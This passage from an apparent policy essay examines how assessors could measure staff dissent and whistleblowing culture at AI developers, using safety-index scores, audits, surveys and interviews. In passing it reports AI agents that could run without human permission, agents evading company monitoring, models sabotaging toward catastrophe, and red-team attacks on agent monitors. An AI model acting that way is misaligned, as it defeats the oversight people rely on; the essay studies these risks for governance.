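The list sensibly treats active use of a channel as healthy, as the hospital and hotline studies would suggest, and also considers how the company responds to reports. But the items are only examples, and a company can satisfy the measure without running a survey. The code also doesn't say what share of staff should feel comfortable, how many reports would count as active use, or who decides whether the company acted appropriately. Nor does it require companies to publish survey results, so the EU's AI Office might learn something about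 a company's culture that outsiders never see.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, grades nine developers in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). Three of the index's four governance indicators concern whistleblowing: whether the company's policy is public, how good the policy is, and the company's reporting culture and track record. To score quality, the institute rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, using public documents and companies' survey answers.

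| Company | Policy quality | Track record in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | No known retaliation |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Several employment disputes at Google |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Exit agreements, Beiermeister's dismissal |
| Meta | 4.7 | Enforcement of a former director's promise not to criticise it |
| xAI | 1.0 | A leak about the use of staff's faces to train Grok |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.5 | Dismissal in 2021 of an employee who had accused her manager of sexual assault |
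| Mistral | 0.5 | No public record |
| DeepSeek | 0.0 | No public record |
| Z.ai | 0.0 | No public record |

The institute gave no points where it found no information, so a company with a score of zero may have a good policy, a bad one or none. The top three scores are too close together to rank those companies, but their scores on individual items differ more. OpenAI got full marks and Anthropic got none for promising to acknowledge a report within seven days and to give feedback within three months. The marks were reversed for letting investigators and anonymous reporters write to each other.

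OpenAI's score on one item seems to have foreshadowed a later dispute. The institute checked whether each policy protected staff who report AI risks to outside safety bodies and regulators. Anthropic and Google scored 10 and OpenAI scored 0. About three months later, OpenAI fired Korbak, who says it was over his contact with METR. OpenAI disputes his account, and one match among 29 items could be luck. Still, reading a policy in detail can reveal a particular weakness that its average score doesn't show.

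Meta received a respectable score, but the institute concluded that the company undermined its own policy by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director who wrote a critical memoir. The institute reports that she faces a $50,000 fine each time she breaks the agreement.

The track record is the hardest of the three indicators to interpret, partly because it covers disputes of every kind. One entry for Google concerns an engineer who says the company dismissed him for protesting against military work for Israel, which Google denies. Another concerns a sales employee who complained about a manager's sexual remarks to clients, and whose claims a tribunal rejected. These cases may show something about how Google treats people who complain, but neither was about whether a model was safe.

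For this indicator, the institute's standard of good practice includes an anonymous survey in which at least 70% of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. The entries for the nine companies cite no such survey. The threshold is also not very demanding. In 2017, 69% of NRC staff agreed with a similar statement, even though the agency's own study documented widespread worry about reprisal. Another part of the standard is that few leaks reach the public, because the company resolves problems internally, but leaks would also be rare at a company whose staff were too frightened to talk.

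### Audits and METR's pilot

An auditor with access to a company could learn some things that an index doesn't show. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine developers' decision-making as well as their models. Auditors would see confidential material, including governance records, and interview staff. They could look in the records for objections that managers had overruled and ask staff about objections that nobody had written down.

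Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance. At the lowest, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues do not think the top two levels are feasible yet, and they recommend the second level as a near-term goal for leading developers.

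Auditors would monitor fast-changing features of a model continuously but review slower-changing matters, such as safety culture, only periodically. But culture may sometimes change quickly. If the October dismissals had the effect the three researchers described, a September audit of OpenAI's culture could have been out of date within days. The proposal also provides for extra reviews after major changes, but its examples are new releases and serious incidents, not the dismissal of safety staff.

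METR tried a limited version of this kind of access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. The companies also answered questions about how they used and monitored AI internally. METR concluded that AI agents could plausibly start running on a small scale without human knowledge or permission, but could not yet make such an operation hard to stop.

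METR's executive summary does not mention that METR looked for or found disagreement among staff. This is understandable, since METR was studying the behaviour of AI agents and the safeguards around them. But employees' doubts about those safeguards would have been relevant, because the companies supplied much of the information.

The terms of the pilot would have made such doubts difficult to publish anyway. Companies could remove confidential details, and METR noted a removal only when it thought the missing details mattered greatly to its conclusions. It sometimes held back unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that were not central to the assessment. An account of one engineer's overruled objection might well be such a claim. Any company could also have withdrawn without explanation before approving the release of its information, and readers would not have known.

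METR acknowledged these limits, and it did secure the right to publish without the companies' approval. It said it depends on good relationships with the companies it assesses. This gives it a reason to avoid asking their staff whom they disagree with, whereas the NRC does not need a plant's goodwill to interview its workers.

### Companies with no public record

The index found no public reports of whistleblowing, retaliation, disputes over non-disclosure agreements or leaks at DeepSeek and Z.ai in China or at Mistral in France. Its expert panel did not treat this as a better record than OpenAI's or Google's, and gave DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral an F for governance.

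The panel was right not to give companies credit for having no public disputes. Suppose two companies each have five serious disputes about safety a year. At the first, one dispute in ten becomes public, and at the second, one in a hundred. The chance of seeing no disputes for two years is about 35% at the first company and about 90% at the second. A company with no disputes would always have a clean record, so a clean record does little to show whether a company is like that one or like the second.

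A blank entry means more at a company where a dispute would be likely to become public. The EU directive protects Mistral's employees, while DeepSeek's and Z.ai's work under a different legal system and may attract less attention from the foreign journalists whose reports fill much of the index. A small company also has fewer people who could disagree. An F for disclosing nothing is therefore a fair judgment of openness, but it is not evidence that managers at these companies punish dissent.

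Information missing from the index can also become public suddenly. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, and Kim filed his lawsuit against xAI six days later. The index therefore included xAI staff's unease about their privacy but not Kim's dismissal in September 2025.

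## Which measures of dissent an assessor of AI developers could use

Until recently, outside evaluators mostly saw what AI developers chose to send them. When METR reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, it worked only from that report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but redacted nothing, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Access is now widening. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team the kind of access employees have. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November, although the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that these fall short of what Altman promised in September.

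Evaluators who can talk to staff could measure dissent, but few proposals include this. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes that evaluators working inside developers begin by assessing the monitoring of AI agents, the security controls on those agents, and model alignment. Brundage and colleagues include safety culture in their proposed audits and note that existing outside assessments rarely cover it. Either kind of assessment could add the measures below.

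| Measure | What it captures | Who could collect it | How a company could game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymous survey on raising concerns | Fear of speaking up and doubt that it would help | Evaluators inside the company, or an outside survey firm | Mix safety staff's answers with everyone else's |
| Gap between safety staff's and leaders' risk estimates | Disagreement that nobody has volunteered | Evaluators inside the company | Circulate an official estimate first |
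| Share of logged objections answered with reasons, and time taken | How managers respond | Internal or outside auditors | Log easy objections and send standard replies |
| Ratio of outside to internal complaints | Trust in internal channels | A regulator with both counts | Punish contact with outsiders |
| Departures of safety staff | People leaving over safety, among many other reasons | Anyone, roughly | Change job titles or pay critics to stay |
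| Confidential interviews | Objections that nobody wrote down | Evaluators or a law firm | Choose or coach the interviewees |
| Minority opinions attached to release decisions | Overruled dissent and the reasons for it | The company, with copies to an auditor | Appoint mild critics |

### Anonymous surveys and the people who don't answer

The nuclear survey by Morrow and colleagues is the best evidence that workers' answers about raising concerns can signal later trouble, though the relationship was modest. An AI developer's safety team is far smaller than the workforce in that survey, so each person who doesn't reply affects the results more.

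Suppose 40 of a safety team's 60 members answer a survey, and 12 of the 40 (30%) say they would not raise a concern. If all 20 who did not answer would raise one, the true share of the team that would not is 12 of 60, or 20%. If none of the 20 would, it is 32 of 60, or 53%. Surveying people elsewhere in the company would not narrow this range, because the uncertainty comes from the 20 team members who did not answer.

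Fear can even make the result look better. If 8 of the 12 worried respondents decide next year that the survey isn't anonymous and don't answer it, only 4 of the remaining 32 will say they would keep quiet. The share who would keep quiet falls from 30% to 12.5%, although nobody has become more willing to speak.

The assessor could choose ten of the 20 at random and persuade them to answer an outside interviewer. If five of those ten would keep quiet, then between 17 and 27 of the 60 would (28% to 45%), and the best estimate is 37%.

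Members of a small team may doubt that anyone can protect their identity. A method called randomized response helps. Each person privately tosses a coin, says they would keep quiet if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails, so no single answer incriminates anyone. If all 60 took part and 18 would in fact keep quiet, about 39 would give that answer. The assessor could estimate the 18 by doubling 39 and subtracting 60, but the coin tosses alone would typically throw the estimate off by six or seven people, or about 11 percentage points.

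The assessor, not the company, should decide whom to survey, because that choice affects the result. The same twelve worried people would be 30% of 40 respondents on a safety team but 1.2% of 1,000 respondents across a company.

### Asking staff and leaders the same question

Feynman uncovered a disagreement about the shuttle by asking questions, so nobody had to volunteer it. AI developers already use staff opinion in related ways. xAI's safety framework mentions surveying employees about future developments in AI, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). Anthropic based its judgment of how far a model could automate research mainly on a survey of 16 employees, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains. With 16 people, one changed answer moves the result by about six percentage points.

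A gap between staff's and leaders' risk estimates is harder to interpret at an AI developer than it was at NASA. People who fear AI may seek out safety jobs, so they would probably give higher estimates than executives even at a well-run company. By Marks's account, there may be no gap at Anthropic. Also, no one can quickly check an estimate of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe within ten years. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control from people.

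Answers to questions about the near future are easier to check. Charnock and colleagues suggest asking technical staff whether current alignment techniques will stay reliable for the next three, six and twelve months. An assessor could also ask staff how likely it is that an AI agent will get past the company's monitoring by June, or that the company will miss a deadline in its safety framework.

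Forecasters grade probability estimates with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). Lower scores are better. In an invented example, safety staff give each of 20 possible events a 30% chance, while leaders give each a 3% chance.

| Events that happen | Staff's score | Leaders' score |
|---|---|---|
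| 1 of 20 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| 5 of 20 | 0.19 | 0.24 |

Within a year, the assessor would have some evidence about which group to believe. But the groups' answers have to be independent, so the assessor should question both at the same time, before leaders can tell everyone the official estimate.

### Objections on file

Studies of cockpits and hospitals suggest that how an organization responds to concerns is more informative than how many concerns people raise. An auditor could check whether someone with authority gave a reasoned answer to each safety objection that staff logged before a release, and how long the answer took.

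Internal auditors are well placed to assess dissent because they work for the company but report directly to its board. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) propose that internal auditors examine how staff escalate problems and how the company controls decisions to override safeguards. They expect such audits to cost less than tests of models and to stay valid for longer, because a company's decision-making changes more slowly than its models. Auditors employed by the company may find it hard to criticise their own executives, but an internal head of audit can bring in outside specialists to do the work. Outside auditors could also read the company's records. At the level of auditing that Brundage and colleagues recommend for leading developers, they would see release checklists, escalation logs and records of decisions.

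The average response time and the share of objections answered are both easy to distort. If managers answer four objections in ten days each and leave a fifth open for 200 days, the average for closed cases is still ten days. If they answer only four of ten serious objections, the share answered is 40%, but it rises to 94% if the company also logs and answers 90 minor suggestions. The auditor should therefore count open cases, separate objections by seriousness, and ask a random sample of objectors whether the reply dealt with their point.

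Companies' descriptions of their own procedures are a poor substitute for measuring dissent. In an earlier questionnaire from the Future of Life Institute, Google chose the answer promising acknowledgment within 7 days, updates within 30 and an outcome within 90. OpenAI and xAI said their policies set no deadlines. OpenAI also chose "Full" when asked about protection for disclosures to outsiders such as journalists and civil-society groups, but its explanatory note mentioned only government agencies.

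### Outside complaints and departures

The ratio of outside to internal complaints would resemble the comparison that NRC staff suggested for nuclear plants in 1997, and it would have the same weakness where people are afraid to use either route. It is probably the least useful of the seven measures for AI developers. Most assessors could not calculate it, because they would need the internal count from the company and the outside count from the authorities. The numbers would also be tiny. If staff made ten complaints internally and one to a regulator, one more complaint to the regulator would double the ratio.

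Departures are much easier to count, but there is little evidence that they predict accidents, and they vary a lot by chance. A safety team of 60 that loses 15% of its members in a typical year would average nine departures. By chance alone, it would lose 14 or more in about 6% of years, and reporters would probably describe that as a mass departure. In any one year, an assessor watching six such teams would have a 30% chance of seeing at least one lose that many.

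Money also affects when people leave. Some wait for their shares to vest or for a share sale, so several may leave at once for reasons unrelated to safety. Others may accept a retention payment and not raise their concerns.

An independent interviewer could ask former employees why they left, if their contracts allow them to answer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its employment and exit agreements contain no non-disparagement clauses, except where an individual and the company have agreed not to criticise each other. Its confidentiality clauses can still limit some public statements, though not reports to regulators. Since an assessor is neither the public nor a regulator, it should get written confirmation that former employees may speak to it.

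### Confidential interviews

Interviews are the best way to find objections that nobody wrote down. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, 2025) note that employees sometimes tell outside reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior managers. Such disclosures are the main benefit of interviews for an assessor of dissent, though Charnock and colleagues list the possibility of them among the drawbacks for developers of letting evaluators talk to staff.

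Homewood and colleagues also explain why people hold back from reviewers. Besides fear and a sense of futility, the reasons include wanting to protect high pay and worrying about breaching confidentiality agreements. They compare possible reviewers and suggest that no type of firm is ideal. Evaluation firms such as METR understand advanced AI but have no experience of compliance reviews, while law firms are skilled interviewers but know little about AI. Legal privilege can protect what a law firm learns, which may make a company more willing to cooperate but could also keep the findings from the public.

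A few interviews can reveal widespread fear but may miss a particular hazard. Suppose again that 18 of 60 team members would not raise a concern, and that half of those 18 would admit it in private. Twelve interviews with randomly chosen members would have about an 89% chance of reaching at least one person who admits it. But if only three members know about a certain flaw, and each has a 50% chance of mentioning it in an interview, the chance of hearing about the flaw is 27%. Interviewing all 60 would raise that to 88%. It would also protect the people who talk, because being interviewed would not single anyone out.

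Security rules can undermine this protection. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers supervise evaluators' activity to prevent leaks. That is reasonable when an evaluator is handling a model's code, but when the evaluator is interviewing staff, a company employee sitting outside the room will know how long each person spent there.

### Minority opinions

A minority opinion attached to a release decision would record overruled dissent while it could still affect the outcome. The readiness papers for Challenger's last flight included no minority opinion.

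The closest precedent at an AI developer is *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, October 2025), which estimated the risk that Anthropic's deployed models would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe and judged it very low but not negligible. Anthropic published the report with two written reviews, one by an internal team and one by METR (*Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, 2025). Both reviews endorsed the overall conclusion but questioned some of the arguments and evidence. Bowman and colleagues did not accept every criticism and thought more time could have settled some of the disagreements, but they published without waiting for consensus.

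Readers could see Anthropic's staff disagree in their own words, but the models were already in use, so nobody was objecting to a release. A developer could go further by having everyone who reviews a release write down a recommendation, with reasons, before they meet. If five people reviewed each of ten releases and each had an independent 10% chance of objecting, the chance of no objections would be about 0.5%. A long run of unanimous approvals would suggest that people were not writing down what they thought.

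The company could choose agreeable reviewers or assign someone to object. Nemeth's experiments suggest that an assigned objector is a poor substitute for a sincere dissenter. The company's lawyers may also prefer that nobody write anything down. Homewood and colleagues warn that a review could help establish negligence if it showed that a company knew of a danger and did not respond appropriately. Charnock and colleagues add that courts may be able to obtain documents once a company has shared them with evaluators. A lack of minority opinions may therefore reflect legal advice rather than agreement.

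### How AI developers differ from plants and hospitals

Researchers compared 63 nuclear sites, but the Future of Life Institute's latest index covers only nine AI developers. With nine companies, a correlation has to be stronger than about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and the correlations between staff surveys and nuclear plants' performance were much weaker. Developers also have no long accident record to compare with. Comparing teams, or following the same team over time, is more promising. METR's pilot has at least shown that one evaluator can collect information from several developers at once.

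Many employees of AI developers own shares in the company, so an engineer who delays a major release might reduce the value of her colleagues' savings, unlike a nurse who questions a dose. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people acted dishonestly as a group when they shared the rewards. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company, but the staff they interview often do.

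AI researchers can also find other jobs easily, which makes some of them bolder but leads others to leave instead of arguing.

Some objectors, such as Coxon, disagree with the company's whole purpose. If an assessor counted every such objection as unanswered, a company that hired its critics would look worse than one that turned them away. The assessor should therefore ask separately whether the company ought to build such systems and whether a particular release meets its published safety rules, since a critic and an enthusiast could agree on the second question.

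To protect trade secrets, an assessor may have to publish only the number of serious objections and its opinion of the replies, and give the details to the board. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the audit team, on company premises. They also want auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without an adequate reason. Otherwise, a company could hide any embarrassing objection by calling it a trade secret.

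### Whether measurement would chill or stage dissent

Measuring dissent could reduce it. Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators cannot see. If engineers learn that an assessor is counting disagreements on the company's messaging system, they may start having those arguments by phone, which would also leave the company without a written record of them.

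Managers who need evidence of a healthy culture could also stage dissent by asking staff for a few harmless objections each quarter and answering them all well.

As precautions, the assessor can ask people for their views instead of searching their messages, keep individual answers outside the company, and publish no results for very small groups. Nobody should set a target for the number of objections. Homewood and colleagues suggest paying bonuses for complying with safety commitments, but a bonus tied to dissent figures would reward managers for discouraging complaints or inventing them.

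Charnock and colleagues point out that a predictable schedule gives a company time to select documents and influence staff. They discuss unannounced visits, and reviews that follow events such as serious incidents or failed safeguards. The dismissal of safety staff should also prompt a review, because that is when their colleagues are most likely to change what they are willing to say.

Evaluators who stay at a company for a long time may win the trust of its staff but also grow too friendly with its managers. To counter this, Charnock et al. propose that the evaluators' colleagues who work elsewhere periodically check the findings.

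An assessor could test whether a survey has a chilling effect by introducing it in a randomly chosen half of the teams first, then comparing how many objections each half raises over the next few months. With a dozen teams, this would detect only a large effect.

### Testing a measure before a catastrophe

An assessor could test these measures without waiting for a disaster. The assessor would record each team's results now and deposit a dated copy with a third party, along with a statement of which results count as warnings and which later events count as failures. The failures could include breaches of the company's own safety framework, corrected safety claims and reported incidents, which are all common enough to be useful.

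A developer can breach a commitment only if the commitment is precise. Homewood and colleagues quote Anthropic's framework as saying that the company "may also solicit external expert input", which Anthropic cannot breach because it doesn't require the company to do anything. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* is easier to check because it would have a developer run at least brief tests each time the effective computing power used in training doubles, and before giving a model new tools.

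Corrections and incidents have both already happened. METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, and expected the company to revise the public version. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists failures covered in the company's August report, including one in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions.

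Disclosed failures have the same weakness as hospital incident reports, because a more candid company will disclose more of them. Anthropic could look worse than a developer that publishes no such list. Evaluators therefore have to find some of the failures used in the test themselves, with equal effort at each company. Charnock and colleagues report that one METR employee spent three weeks in March 2026 attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring AI agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. Repeating that exercise at every developer would produce failure data that depend less on each company's candor, as chart reviews did for Edmondson's research.

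An assessor could collect enough data to test whether warnings predict breaches. Following five teams at each of six developers for eight quarters would produce 240 results. Suppose 60 of these are warnings and breaches follow 24 of the 240. If warnings did not predict breaches, about six of the 24 breaches would follow a warning, and the probability of 12 or more doing so would be less than 1%. The real evidence would be weaker, because teams at one company share managers and a team with a breach in one quarter may well have another in the next.

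Whoever decides whether a breach occurred should not know the dissent results. The assessor should also compare teams with similar histories of breaches, to see whether dissent helps predict breaches better than those histories alone. If the overall results stay sealed until the trial ends, a company is less likely to act on a warning and prevent the breach it predicted, which would make the warning look false. The assessor would still have to report any specific danger at once.

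Even if a trial showed that dissent predicts missed tests and wrong claims, dissent might not predict a catastrophe, just as injury rates at the Texas City refinery did not predict the explosion there.

### A trigger for inspection or a score

An assessor can use these measures to decide where to look more closely, or combine them into a score for each company. Scoring is risky even when done carefully. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave xAI 75% for "speak-up culture" because xAI's framework promises anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute later gave the company's whistleblowing policy 1.0 out of 10. Both scores were based on what xAI had written or told the assessors about its rules, so neither can be used to tell whether Kim's account of his dismissal is true.

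Calculating a score also requires deciding whether more objections are good or bad. A trigger doesn't require that decision, since a sharp rise and a sharp fall can both be reasons to ask questions. Mistakes with a trigger also do less harm. A false alarm takes up some staff time, while a mistaken public score can damage an honest company and reward one whose employees are afraid to object.

For the team of 60, the assessor might interview everyone if survey responses fell from 40 to 32, if the highest possible share of silent members exceeded half, or if the company released a model while a serious objection was still open. The original survey would already meet the second condition because the share could be as high as 53%, even though the headline result was only 30%.

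Triggers make it hard for outsiders to check whether an assessor treats companies alike. The NRC had the same problem after it abandoned standard indicators. Publishing the exact thresholds in advance would make them easier to game. The assessor could instead deposit them with a third party, then publish them at the end of each year, along with how many times each company crossed one and how the assessor responded.

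If a follow-up shows that managers are suppressing a serious objection, the assessor needs someone to report it to. Charnock and colleagues propose that the findings be reviewed by a senior employee responsible for safety, that serious or unresolved problems go to the board or another oversight body, and that the worst problems eventually go to government. An objection to that senior employee's own decision should go straight to the board.
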